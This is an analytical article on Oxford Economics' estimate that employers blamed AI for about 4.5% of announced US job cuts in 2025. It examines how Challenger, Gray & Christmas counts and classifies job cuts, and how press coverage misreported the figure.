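# The Oxford Economics estimate of AI's share of US job cuts in 2025

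## What Oxford Economics reported in January 2026

On 7 January 2026 the British forecasting firm Oxford Economics reported that employers had named artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, about 4.5% of all the cuts US employers announced in that period. The counts came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. It publishes a monthly tally of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. The press cited the percentage widely, usually as evidence that AI was not yet taking many jobs.

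Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, cites an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses from AI. Some large employers were also cutting staff while spending more on AI, and the connection between the two was not always clear. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 as it expanded its AI investment, but according to ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI*, the company said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy.

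### The firm and the briefing

Oxford Economics began in 1981 as a commercial venture with Oxford University's business college. It now has more than 450 economists and analysts and sells forecasts, economic models and advice to governments, central banks and companies. Its global macro team published the AI figures in a research briefing for clients, *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). Ben May, its director of global macro research, spoke for the firm in the press. May joined in 2014 after seven years at the Bank of England and more than six at the consultancy Capital Economics, according to the speaker notes for the firm's webinar *AI and the economy* (2026).

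According to TechRadar's *Could AI be a scapegoat in layoffs?*, the briefing concluded that there was not yet "any compelling evidence" for substantially raising near-term forecasts of either unemployment or productivity. Oxford Economics based this judgement partly on the share of job cuts that employers blamed on AI.

Readers must register to see the full text. Without registering, they can read only a short summary on the firm's website and the passages that journalists quoted. Press accounts mostly agree on the main figures but differ on some details. The most detailed paraphrase, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*, reports that the share of Americans aged 22 to 27 with a university education has risen from 32% to 35% since 2019. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, a Fortune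 article, that the share had reached 35% by 2019.

### The figures

Three terms are needed to read the numbers correctly. An *announced job cut* is a job that an employer has publicly said it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has yet left. An *AI-attributed cut* is an announced job cut that Challenger files under "Artificial Intelligence", going by what the employer said. The *AI share* is the ratio of the two over the same period:

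AI share = AI-attributed cuts ÷ all announced job cuts

Both counts are of jobs, not announcements, although Challenger's releases switch between "job cuts", "layoff plans" and "job cut announcements". A single announcement can add thousands of jobs. Telecommunications companies announced 15,139 cuts in November 2025, most of them from Verizon.

Oxford Economics, as Lichtenberg reports, gave four main figures for January to November 2025:

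- Employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 cuts.
- Those cuts made up 4.5% of the total.
- They also made up over 75% of all the AI-attributed cuts since 2023, the year in which Challenger first recorded AI as a reason.
- Employers put 245,000 cuts, more than four times as many, down to market and economic conditions.

The *Challenger Report* (2025), which the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas released on 4 December, lists 1,170,821 announced job cuts, including 54,694 attributed to AI and 245,086 to market and economic conditions. It puts AI-attributed cuts since 2023 at 71,683. Oxford Economics' figures are rounded from these, except its 4.5% share for AI, since 54,694 is about 4.7% of 1,170,821.

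The 4.5% share was small, but the 75% reflects rapid growth from almost nothing. Challenger had recorded only about 17,000 AI-attributed cuts in 2023 and 2024 together, less than a third of the number for the first eleven months of 2025. Oxford Economics acknowledged the trend, and the first finding in its summary is that more firms are blaming AI for job losses. The rise has continued since, with Challenger counting 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The 4.5% therefore applies only to 2025.

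### The argument

Put together from the summary and the quoted passages, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Employers attribute few job cuts to AI: nearly 55,000 in eleven months, about 4.5% of the cuts they announced.
2. Even that number is probably too high, because investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or past over-hiring.
3. Job loss as a whole is far larger. Between 1.5 and 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in a typical month.
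4. If firms were replacing workers with AI at scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and in general it is not.
5. So firms are not, for now, replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

The conclusion is about scale. Oxford Economics accepted that there was anecdotal evidence of job losses in sectors exposed to automation, and denied only that these added up to much across the economy. On that point the comparison with total job loss gives the argument a wide margin. Nearly 55,000 cuts in eleven months is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the workers who lose their jobs each month. Had employers under-reported AI tenfold, the figure would still be only about 3%. (The comparison is a loose one, since most dismissals never appear in a public announcement and so carry no stated reason that Challenger could record.)

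The claim that the count is too high has weaker support. The economists wrote that they "suspect" some firms of presenting bad news as good news, but neither the summary nor the press accounts estimate how many firms do this or how many cuts are involved. The claim also depends on most of the errors inflating the count. Some employers may leave AI out of their announcements to avoid a public argument about automation, which would make the count too low.

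Productivity is useful additional evidence because it does not depend on what employers say about themselves. Oxford Economics described productivity growth across the US, Japan, the Eurozone and the UK since the release of generative AI as "weak and volatile", but accepted that gains from a new technology often take years to appear.

Oxford Economics' conclusion that firms are not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale also depends on what "replacing" means. The briefing cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis which found that unemployment had risen more in sectors that report more use of AI. The firm responded that companies trying out AI have to pay for it, and may do so by cutting other budgets, including wages. ITPro quotes the team as allowing that higher AI spending may be causing lower headcounts in some sectors, without AI having taken over the work. The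 distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the conclusion considerably. A worker dismissed to pay for an AI project has still lost a job that would exist if the employer had not adopted AI, which is what *displacement* means here, and the conclusion does not rule out displacement of this sort.

The briefing also gives several reasons why AI might replace workers slowly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions the payments company Klarna, whose chief executive said it planned to reverse some of 700 AI-linked job cuts after customer service got worse. US surveys suggested that AI adoption had levelled off or even fallen at large firms, where Oxford Economics would expect to see the most replacement. Saving time on single tasks does not necessarily make a whole company more productive, because work may pile up at the next stage. For example, if AI helps jobseekers send more applications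 and employers screen them faster, the result may only be more applications from unsuitable people.

Much of the briefing is about recent graduates. Their unemployment rate in the US rose from about 3.9% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to a peak of 5.5% in March 2025, then fell to about 4.9% by August. Oxford Economics attributed the rise mainly to a cooling labour market, since graduate unemployment usually rises faster than the overall rate in a downturn and the countries with the weakest labour markets saw the largest increases. It said the number of graduates looking for work had also grown, particularly in the Eurozone.

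Oxford Economics still thought that AI could displace many workers in some sectors in the longer term. It said disruption could rise quickly if the technology improved and more companies adopted it, but treated this as a risk and left it out of its central forecast. Two months later, the firm's *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) similarly called mass unemployment from AI improbable, because it would require AI to bring huge productivity gains and also mainly replace workers instead of making them more productive. The firm conceded that AI might prove better at automating jobs than earlier technologies had been.

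### What the firm did and did not do

Oxford Economics calculated the AI share by dividing one figure published by Challenger by another. It did not count any job cuts itself. It based the rest of its case on comparisons of existing unemployment, productivity and education statistics, and on research by others. Nothing in the summary or the quoted passages suggests that it surveyed employers, collected new data on layoffs, or estimated how many of the lost jobs would have remained without AI.

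Relying on Challenger's data is reasonable and normal in a client briefing, but it limits how far readers can trust the 4.5% figure. Its accuracy depends on how well Challenger sorted the announcements and how candid the employers were, and Oxford Economics' reputation does not improve it. Oxford Economics and Challenger also don't count as two sources that agree with each other. An independent check has to start from different data, as the Budget Lab at Yale University did. Rogelberg describes how its researchers tracked changes in the mix of occupations and the length of unemployment among people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI, and found no sign of large-scale disruption in either.

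### How the claim changed in retelling

The most common error was to report announced job cuts as job losses. TechRadar wrote that AI accounted for around one in 20 US job losses during most of 2025, and Greenberg, in *Are AI-related Enterprise Layoffs Being Overblown?*, put it at 4.5% of all job losses in the period. Oxford Economics' own figure for US job losses is 1.5 to 1.8 million a month, or 16.5 to 19.8 million over the eleven months. The 55,000 cuts attributed to AI equal between one in 300 and one in 360 of those losses. The error makes AI's share look more than thirteen times as large as it would on that comparison, even though both articles argued that AI's role had been exaggerated.

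ITPro and Greenberg also reported, incorrectly, that employers had blamed most of the remaining cuts on the economy. Employers cited market and economic conditions for about 21% of announced cuts. The largest category, at 293,753, was the cuts that Challenger attributes to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's programme to shrink the federal workforce and its contracts.

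Other coverage omitted the economists' hedges. They suspected that *some* firms were using AI as cover, but ITPro's headline extended this to businesses in general, and Greenberg opened by stating that AI "isn't really leading to redundancies". The Indian news site LatestLY presented the briefing as a finding about technology layoffs, although the 4.5% covers every industry and the federal government.

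IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics* gives AI's share of layoffs as 4.5% in one paragraph, with nearly 55,000 cuts, and as 4.9% in the next, with 50,000. It credits the second comparison to Fortune, but Lichtenberg's Fortune article gives only the 4.5% figure. It also misnames the report, using a slightly altered version of the title of Oxford Economics' *The AI Paradox* (2018), a study with the networking company Cisco that predicted 6.5 million US workers would have to find a new profession over the following decade.

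The phrase "corporate fiction" seems to have come from Fortune. It is in the headline of Lichtenberg's article, which adds that Oxford Economics "suggests" as much, but it is not in the passages the article quotes from the briefing, the firm's public summary, or the quotations that other outlets printed. IBTimes UK then put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to Oxford Economics.

Rogelberg made a subtler mistake in Fortune the following month, citing the 4.5% as support for the idea of *AI washing*, in which companies blame AI for cuts they made mainly for other reasons. A low AI share shows that employers seldom blame AI, but it cannot show whether they are telling the truth when they do. If AI washing were very common, one would expect the share to be higher. Oxford Economics based its own case for AI washing on reasoning about what investors like to hear.

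NewsNation's *AI isn’t behind most layoffs* described the cuts more carefully, as announced plans, named Challenger as the source, and gave the total behind the percentage, roughly 1.2 million. That total covers all of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas published it the day after the briefing came out, in *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), which lists 54,836 AI-attributed cuts out of 1,206,374.

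## What counts as an announced job cut

The percentage in Oxford Economics' briefing is a share of announced job cuts, so its meaning depends on what Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts. Some of the plans the firm counts lead to dismissals within days. Others lead to years of not replacing people who retire, and a few are never carried out.

### The firm behind the tally

According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *About us*, James E. Challenger lost his job in 1961, found little support for people out of work, and in 1966 founded the first outplacement firm in the US. Its services for dismissed staff include a job-search coach, help with CVs and interviews, and software for finding vacancies. The firm also helps employers plan layoffs and write the notices to staff, according to its *Outplacement For companies*. *Return on investment of high-quality outplacement programs*, a 2005 article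 on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the usual sales argument that laid-off workers find new jobs sooner and remaining staff work better if they see that the employer has looked after those who left.

The tally is good publicity for the firm, which therefore gains from a count that attracts attention. News organisations report it every month, often with a comment from Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer. Some of the employers it counts may also be the firm's customers. There is no sign that this leads the firm to inflate the total. It publicises low months as well as high ones, and the headline of its January 2026 release was that job cuts had fallen to their lowest level in 17 months.

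### Sources and method

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' monthly releases contain very little about method. Neither *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025) nor the release for December 2025 includes a list of sources, a minimum size for a job-cut plan, or a rule for plans that an employer later enlarges, repeats or drops.

Challenger's tally appears to draw on a mixture of press reports, company statements and filings, and the layoff notices that employers send to state governments. Two outside descriptions of it are too narrow. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) describes the tally as based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, but that data alone would miss plans that companies revealed to their investors, which Challenger includes. An older handbook entry, O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, describes it as a count of layoffs announced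 by public companies, but the largest sector in the 2025 tally was government.

A federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, requires those notices. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) explains that the law applies to employers with at least 100 full-time staff, who must give 60 days' warning of a plant closing or mass layoff. A plant closing is a shutdown that costs 50 or more people their jobs at a site within 30 days. A mass layoff is a loss of 500 or more jobs within 30 days, or of 50 to 499 if that is at least a third of the employer's active workforce. The law doesn't cover layoffs of six months or less, dismissals for cause, resignations or retirements. Some states, including California, New York and Illinois, have broader rules.

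Challenger's tally also includes much smaller cuts. It lists three job cuts in the chemical industry nationwide for December 2024, so at least one entry that month was for three jobs or fewer. But Challenger can only count the small cuts it learns about, and CME Group warns that the tally leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period. Even if there is no formal threshold, large employers are much more likely to appear.

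The releases do not list the individual plans behind the totals, which makes the entries hard to check. For October 2025, *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025), a report from the US public radio programme Marketplace, mentions 48,000 cuts at the parcel company UPS. The largest industry total in Challenger's table for that month is 47,878, for warehousing, so Challenger must have either entered a lower number for UPS or divided the jobs among industries. Washington state's October total of 40,108 is harder to explain. It is nearly three times the 14,000 cuts that Marketplace gives for Amazon, which is based in Seattle, and the release does not show where the others came from.

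### Which jobs the tally includes

An announced job cut does not always mean that someone loses a job. As CME Group (2025) notes, employers may be closing vacancies or withdrawing earlier plans to hire. They may also intend to shrink by attrition, leaving posts empty as people retire or resign, and the tally does not separate this from layoffs. According to a note in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' tables, some of the workers will take early retirement offers or "other special considerations" to leave. Only 1,295 of the cuts in 2025 appear under "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts", but the tables categorize these cuts by stated reason, so a buyout offered during a restructuring could appear under restructuring instead.

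The location of job cuts is also loosely defined. The releases count cuts by "U.S.-based employers", a phrase that specifies where the employer is but not where the jobs are. The state tables place each cut either at the site of the layoff or at the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. The District of Columbia accounts for 303,778 cuts in 2025, a quarter of the national total, because federal agencies have their headquarters there, although most federal employees work elsewhere.

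Challenger records a plan in the month the employer announces it, even if the jobs will disappear over several years. An extreme example is the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G), which told investors on 19 November 2026 that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. According to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), the reduction includes contractors and comes as the company automates more of its supply chain. trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) cites an earlier company filing that listed 52,000 employees in the affected areas, across 35 countries. Based on that figure, the plan would eliminate 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, or more if the 52,000 excludes contractors.

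Challenger, Gray & Christmas' release for November 2026 mentions the plan but doesn't give the number of job cuts counted for it. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, after averaging about 3,400 a month from January to October. Employers in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, announced 15,790, compared with 1,380 in November 2025. Both figures suggest that Challenger counted about 15,600 cuts for the plan, the top of the range, and placed them all in Ohio. Challenger may have used a lower number, but then other consumer products companies and other Ohio employers would both have announced unusually many cuts that month.

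If the entry was about 15,600, Challenger counted jobs from 35 countries under one US state and put four years of cuts into a single month. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, those cuts would average a little over 300 a month. Challenger reported that November's total of 75,321 was 6% higher than a year earlier. Without the P&G entry, the total would have been about 16% lower than a year earlier. If the entry was at the bottom of the range, removing it would still leave a fall of 9%.

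### The size of the count

Challenger counted 1,206,374 announced job cuts in 2025, 58% more than in 2024 and the seventh-highest total for any year since 1989. The six years with higher totals were, from highest to lowest, 2020, 2001, 2002, 2009, 2003 and 2008.

The ranking uses raw counts, not adjusted for the growth of the US workforce since 1989. It is also reliable only if Challenger has searched equally well throughout, which is doubtful for the early years. The 1992 total looks like an estimate, because it is exactly 500,000 and has an unexplained asterisk in the releases. These problems make "seventh since 1989" less precise than it sounds, but they do not affect the comparison between 2025 and 2024.

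A few very large plans can determine the total for a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas gave the approximate number of separate plans for three months of 2025, from which it is possible to work out an average size:

| Month | Separate plans | Announced job cuts | Average per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | roughly 350 | 275,240 | about 790 |
| September | just under 400 | 54,064 | about 135 |
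| October | nearly 450 | 153,074 | about 340 |

March had the fewest plans of the three months but by far the most cuts, mainly because of reductions in the federal government. If Challenger used the figures Marketplace reported, UPS and Amazon together accounted for 40% of October's total. The share of cuts that employers attribute to any one reason, including AI, can therefore depend heavily on the reasons a few companies gave.

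The monthly figures also have a seasonal pattern, which Challenger does not adjust for. Andy Challenger called December "typically slow", and December 2025 had 35,553 cuts, half as many as in November. Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier avoids this problem, but the result can still depend on a single plan, as the P&G example shows.

### The official measure

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures job loss differently. Every month, its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) asks a sample of about 21,000 workplaces how many people left the payroll and whether they quit, were dismissed or left in some other way. The BLS uses the answers to estimate national totals for all employers outside farming, including governments.

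*Layoffs and discharges* are departures that the employer initiated, whether or not it announced them. They include mass layoffs and closures, but also individual firings for poor work and the end of seasonal jobs. Resignations count as quits, and retirements go into a separate category.

This makes JOLTS a much better measure of how many people are dismissed, but it does not record the business reasons for dismissals, so it cannot show how many workers lost their jobs because of AI, tariffs or weak demand. The Challenger tally does record reasons, which is why Oxford Economics needed it despite its gaps.

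The firm's figure for all US job losses from January to November 2025, 16.5 to 19.8 million, is in line with the official estimates of layoffs and discharges. Set against that, the 1,170,821 announced cuts come to:

- 1,170,821 ÷ 19.8 million = 5.9%
- 1,170,821 ÷ 16.5 million = 7.1%

Many announced cuts are not layoffs in the official figures for the same months, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tally captures 6% to 7% of US layoffs. JOLTS does not count cancelled vacancies or jobs abroad, and it classes workers who accept early retirement as retired. The official total for 2025 also excludes cuts that a company announced in November 2025 but planned for 2027.

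Challenger's tally therefore probably covers less than 6% to 7% of US layoffs. If only half of the announced cuts became US layoffs within the period, the share would be about 3% to 3.5%. Some layoffs in 2025 came from plans announced in 2024, which would raise the share, but employers announced far fewer cuts that year. No published count matches Challenger's entries to actual layoffs, so 6% to 7% is only a rough guide to scale.

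Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, found that the layoffs in state layoff notices, known as WARN notices, amount to between 1% and 6% of those in JOLTS, with the highest share in the pandemic year. Challenger's ratio is slightly above that range, as one would expect, because its count includes other announcements as well as the notices.

### Whether announcements predict layoffs

A count that covers a small part of all layoffs can still be a good guide to whether they are rising or falling. The best evidence for this comes from WARN notices. In *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022) added up the workers affected by these notices and found that the total closely tracked JOLTS layoffs. The total also changed before new claims for unemployment benefits, the unemployment rate and private employment did. An earlier analysis, *Using Advance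 Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator*, used notices going back to 1990 and found that the link seemed strongest one month ahead.

These results apply only partly to the Challenger tally. A WARN notice covers a particular workplace and normally comes 60 days before the jobs go, so benefit claims soon follow. A plan to cut jobs by 2030 can't be expected to have the same effect. The tally includes both kinds of announcement and counts all the planned cuts in the month they are announced.

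When the 2025 government shutdown delayed the official jobs report, economists turned to private figures, which the Economic Policy Institute's *Without today's jobs report, next-best data indicate a weakening labor market* called "clearly inferior" to the federal data. Challenger's total for October had almost tripled in a month, to the highest for any October since 2003. But Marketplace reported on 6 November that state unemployment claims had not risen and that the payroll company ADP had found a modest increase in jobs. This comparison is suggestive but came too early to settle much, because most of the workers affected would not yet have left, especially those entitled to 60 days' notice. It does at least contradict CME Group's description of the tally as "basically a rehash" of the weekly claims figures.

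The annual totals are a poor guide to the severity of past recessions. Challenger counted 1,956,876 cuts in 2001 and 1,288,030 in 2009, although the recession of 2008–09 destroyed far more US jobs than the one in 2001. Its 2020 total of 2,304,755 was a record, but employment fell by about 20 million in April of that year alone. Many of the jobs lost that spring were in restaurants, shops and other small workplaces that had no reason to issue an announcement.

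There is less evidence on announced cuts that never happen. CME Group says employers may abandon them if circumstances change, but does not estimate how often. Challenger's releases do not report how many past plans employers carried out, and the firm does not appear to remove those they dropped. O'Reilly says the series is not revised, and recent releases support this. In January 2026 Challenger corrected a comparison in its November report, which had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve of 2024, but it did not change the count. In December 2026 the firm still gave the total for January to November 2025 as 1,170,821, the same figure as a year earlier.

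## What it means for a cut to be attributed to AI

Oxford Economics took its AI figure from a table in which Challenger sorts announced job cuts by *stated reason*, the reason it records based on what the employer said. The 2025 table has 28 categories and lists 54,836 cuts under "Artificial Intelligence". Employers can mean several things when they say they are cutting jobs because of AI, and Challenger has published very little about how it chooses which reason to record.

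### One reason for each cut

The 28 rows of the table in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' year-end release add up to exactly 1,206,374, the number of job cuts announced in 2025. If Challenger had counted some jobs under two reasons, the sum would be higher. Each job must therefore be in only one row, even if the employer gave several reasons for cutting it.

| Stated reason | Announced job cuts, 2025 |
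|---|---|
| DOGE Actions | 293,753 |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 253,206 |
| Closing | 191,480 |
| Restructuring | 133,611 |
| Cost-Cutting | 81,392 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 |
| No Reason Provided | 21,918 |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 |
| The other 20 reasons | 155,959 |
| Total | 1,206,374 |

The other 20 reasons range from bankruptcy, with 38,883 cuts, to relocation abroad, with 20.

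Suppose a retailer closes a call centre with 1,000 staff, and explains that sales have fallen and that a chatbot now answers most customers' questions. Challenger could reasonably file the cuts under closings, market conditions or AI. Choosing AI would add all 1,000 to the AI row, even if weak sales were half the reason, while choosing either of the others would add none. Challenger could also split the jobs between rows without changing the total, but its releases do not mention doing this. The AI row is therefore a poor measure of how much AI contributed to job cuts, because it leaves out cuts for which AI was a secondary reason and counts in full those for which it was the main reason but not the only one.

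The chemical industry, for example, had announced 4,975 job cuts in 2026 by the end of April. Andy Challenger said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' release that AI was the primary reason cited for them, but that foreign competition was "also at play". The table does not show that competition for any cut the firm filed under AI.

The categories also differ in kind. Tariffs and market conditions are causes, closing and restructuring are actions an employer takes, cost-cutting is a goal, and DOGE is the body behind the cuts. The categories can easily overlap, since a company might restructure to cut costs because it has adopted AI. The closing, restructuring and cost-cutting rows together contain 406,483 cuts, more than seven times as many as the AI row, but they don't show why the employers wanted to close, reorganize or save money. AI may have played a part in some of these cuts, but the table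 doesn't show how many.

### How Challenger decides what to file under AI

The AI category has contained different kinds of cuts since Challenger introduced it in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that employers had announced more than 4,600 such cuts since May 2023. In some cases AI had replaced tasks, and in others the employer wanted to free up resources to hire people with AI experience.

The closest thing to a published rule appeared in August 2026 in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026*. Challenger uses the category "Technological Update (possibly AI)" when a company gives new technology as the main reason for layoffs and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts.

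The release illustrates the rule with two announcements. Visa announced a 7% staff cut and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Challenger filed those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nurses' jobs after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the cuts under "possibly AI".

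In both cases Challenger went by how directly the employer had connected the cuts to AI, not by how much of the work AI had taken over. Visa was describing a change still to come, while Montefiore was already using the new software. If the union was right, the nurses were a clearer case of replacement than the Visa staff, but the AI count excludes them. Challenger's approach is understandable, since an outplacement firm cannot inspect other companies' software, but it makes the count depend heavily on employers' wording.

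It is also doubtful whether Challenger applied the same rule throughout 2025. HR Dive reported that in the first half of that year the firm attributed only 75 cuts to AI, but about 20,000 to technology-related factors such as automation. Andy Challenger said it was "our suspicion" that some AI job cuts were in the larger group, which is weaker evidence than an allusion by the employer. The 2026 table also has a separate row for "Technological Update (automation)", which the 2025 table lacks. The 20,219 cuts labelled "possibly AI" in 2025 may therefore include some related to ordinary machinery or software, and it would be wrong to treat them all as hidden AI cuts.

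Almost all of the "possibly AI" cuts in 2025 came in the first half of the year. According to *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025), the count in the AI row had grown from 75 to more than 17,000 by the end of September, while the technological-update figure was still about 20,000. Challenger then added nothing to "possibly AI" for the rest of the year, and only the 12 nurses in the first seven months of 2026.

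Employers may have begun to name AI openly, or Challenger may have begun to classify similar announcements differently. Andy Challenger described a change among employers, saying their messaging had gone "from hedging to aggressively citing it". In either case, some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts could come from how cuts were described or classified, without any change in how AI was used at work.

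Outsiders can rarely check how Challenger classified a particular plan, because its releases seldom give the reason for a named employer's cuts. One exception for 2025 is the 39 cuts at a Californian telehealth provider in October. As of August 2026, these were the only health care cuts that Challenger had attributed to AI.

### Four meanings of "because of AI"

An employer that blames AI for job cuts may mean any of the following:

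- AI already does the work of the people who are leaving.
- The employer expects AI to do that work in future.
- The employer is cutting wages to pay for AI.
- AI has taken the employer's customers.

The software company Salesforce made the plainest claim that AI was already doing the work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What Amazon’s 14,000 job cuts say about a new era* (2025) reports that Salesforce cut roughly 4,000 jobs in September 2025, and that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he needed "less heads". He had said over the summer that AI was doing half the work at the company. According to NewsNation, he also said that AI had already allowed Salesforce to cut thousands of customer support roles.

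If Benioff's account is accurate, these workers lost their jobs to software that could do at least part of their work. But Salesforce sells AI software for customer service, so he was also describing his own product. Checking the claim would require knowing how many customers' problems the software solved by itself, how many it passed on to people, and whether the service got worse. No source shows which category Challenger used for the Salesforce cuts, so they may or may not be among the 54,836.

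Employers more often cite what they expect from AI in the future. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that headlines attribute layoffs to AI when the companies have said only that they expect AI to cover the work. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he said, as Lichtenberg reports. In an October 2025 memo, for example, Goldman Sachs warned of more job cuts and said its efficiency goals had to reflect "the gains that will come from these transformational technologies".

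Challenger's treatment of Visa shows that an expectation can be enough for the firm to attribute a cut to AI. Procter & Gamble's plan to cut product-supply jobs by 2030 may be a much larger example. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) gives AI's share of that month's cuts as 28% and quotes Andy Challenger's comment that the employers citing AI now included "consumer products makers and insurers". He said they were tying AI and automation to "long-term plans". Challenger, Gray & Christmas named no consumer products company except P&G in its November release, so it probably attributed at least part of P&G's plan to AI. If it did, the AI count for November 2026 includes jobs that P&G may not eliminate until 2030.

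Such an expectation can be wrong, as Klarna found when its customer service got worse. Even then, the employer's AI plans may well be the reason the workers lost their jobs. But the cuts are evidence of what managers believe about AI, not that AI can do the work.

Chegg, which sells online homework help, is an example of AI taking an employer's customers. In October 2025 it said it would cut about 45% of its staff, and blamed "the new realities of AI" and a fall in traffic from Google to publishers' websites. Students who might once have paid Chegg for an answer could now get one from a chatbot, so AI was competing with Chegg's product, whether or not it could do the jobs of Chegg's employees.

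Chegg's cuts do not count as displacement, because the company would have lost customers to chatbots even if it had never used AI itself. Challenger could reasonably have listed them under AI, restructuring or "Demand Downturn", a category with 9,802 cuts in 2025, but no source shows which one it chose.

Some announcements do not fit any of the four meanings well. The consulting firm Accenture laid off 11,000 people in September 2025, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that the company could not retrain them for an AI-driven workforce. Accenture still planned to increase its headcount over the following year. It was mainly replacing workers with others who had different skills, so it would be misleading to say that AI took their jobs.

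### Cuts made to pay for AI

Several technology companies have described their layoffs as a way to fund AI. The software company Atlassian said its 1,600 cuts in March 2026 would "self-fund further investment in AI" (The Irish Times, 2026). Another software company, Autodesk, said it was redirecting investment towards AI when it announced about 1,000 cuts, mostly in sales. Meta cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division in January 2026 as it moved money into AI devices.

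None of these explanations requires AI to do anything that the dismissed workers did. Autodesk could have its remaining sales staff take on more customers, or accept fewer sales. Meta could do less work on the metaverse. The cuts follow from a decision about how to spend a limited budget, and a company could make the same decision to pay for a new factory.

Andy Challenger distinguishes between jobs that AI replaces and jobs cut to fund AI. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), he said companies were moving budgets to AI "at the expense of jobs". AI was visibly replacing roles at technology companies, where it could take over coding. Other industries were still testing the technology, which could not replace jobs completely but was still leading to job losses. A month later he said that, whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money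 for those roles is". CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that some technology firms say they are shifting spending from labour to investment in AI.

In April, when AI was the most common stated reason for job cuts, Andy Challenger said technology companies were "often citing AI spend and innovation". Together with Fortune's description of the early count, this suggests that his firm files at least some cuts made to fund AI under AI. It could also file them under cost-cutting or restructuring, depending on how the employer words the announcement. The firm has not published a breakdown, so we don't know how many AI-attributed cuts were made to fund AI.

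Oxford Economics also allowed that AI spending might reduce wage budgets, but accounts of its briefing differ on how common it thought this was. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports only that firms "may be redirecting budgets toward technology". Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* goes further, saying that disruption in specific sectors "often reflects budget reallocations". The weaker claim is safer, because neither account mentions any measurement of how often this happens. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, doesn't specify the frequency either, saying that some narrow layoffs may be connected to automation, while others appear to come from a wish to free up cash for AI or to shrink after overhiring during the pandemic.

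This uncertainty affects Oxford Economics' argument in two ways. If many of the 54,836 cuts were made to pay for AI, then AI replaced fewer than 54,836 workers, which supports the firm's conclusion. But workers cut to pay for AI still lost their jobs because of it. If employers described many such cuts as cost-cutting or restructuring, the AI total would be lower than the number of jobs lost because of AI, even though it included workers AI had not replaced.

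Oxford Economics' productivity evidence is also much less useful for judging whether firms are cutting jobs to pay for AI. Weak productivity growth is evidence against widespread replacement of workers by AI, but a company that cuts its sales team to buy computing power may sell less, at least for a while, and its output per worker need not rise.

### UPS and Amazon

The two largest corporate job cuts reported in October 2025 were at UPS and Amazon. The companies gave quite different explanations for them, though press coverage often put both cuts in the same story about AI.

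UPS said it had cut about 34,000 operational jobs and 14,000 management jobs so far that year. UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, told investors that the company was ready for "the most efficient peak in our history" and kept finding ways "to bring costs down", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. None of the four meanings applies to these statements, which are about efficiency and cost. Automation may have played a part in the cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) mentions "automation-driven restructuring" in warehousing, along with overcapacity after the pandemic, but does not name UPS. Automation in a parcel depot can also mean conveyor belts and sorting machines without AI.

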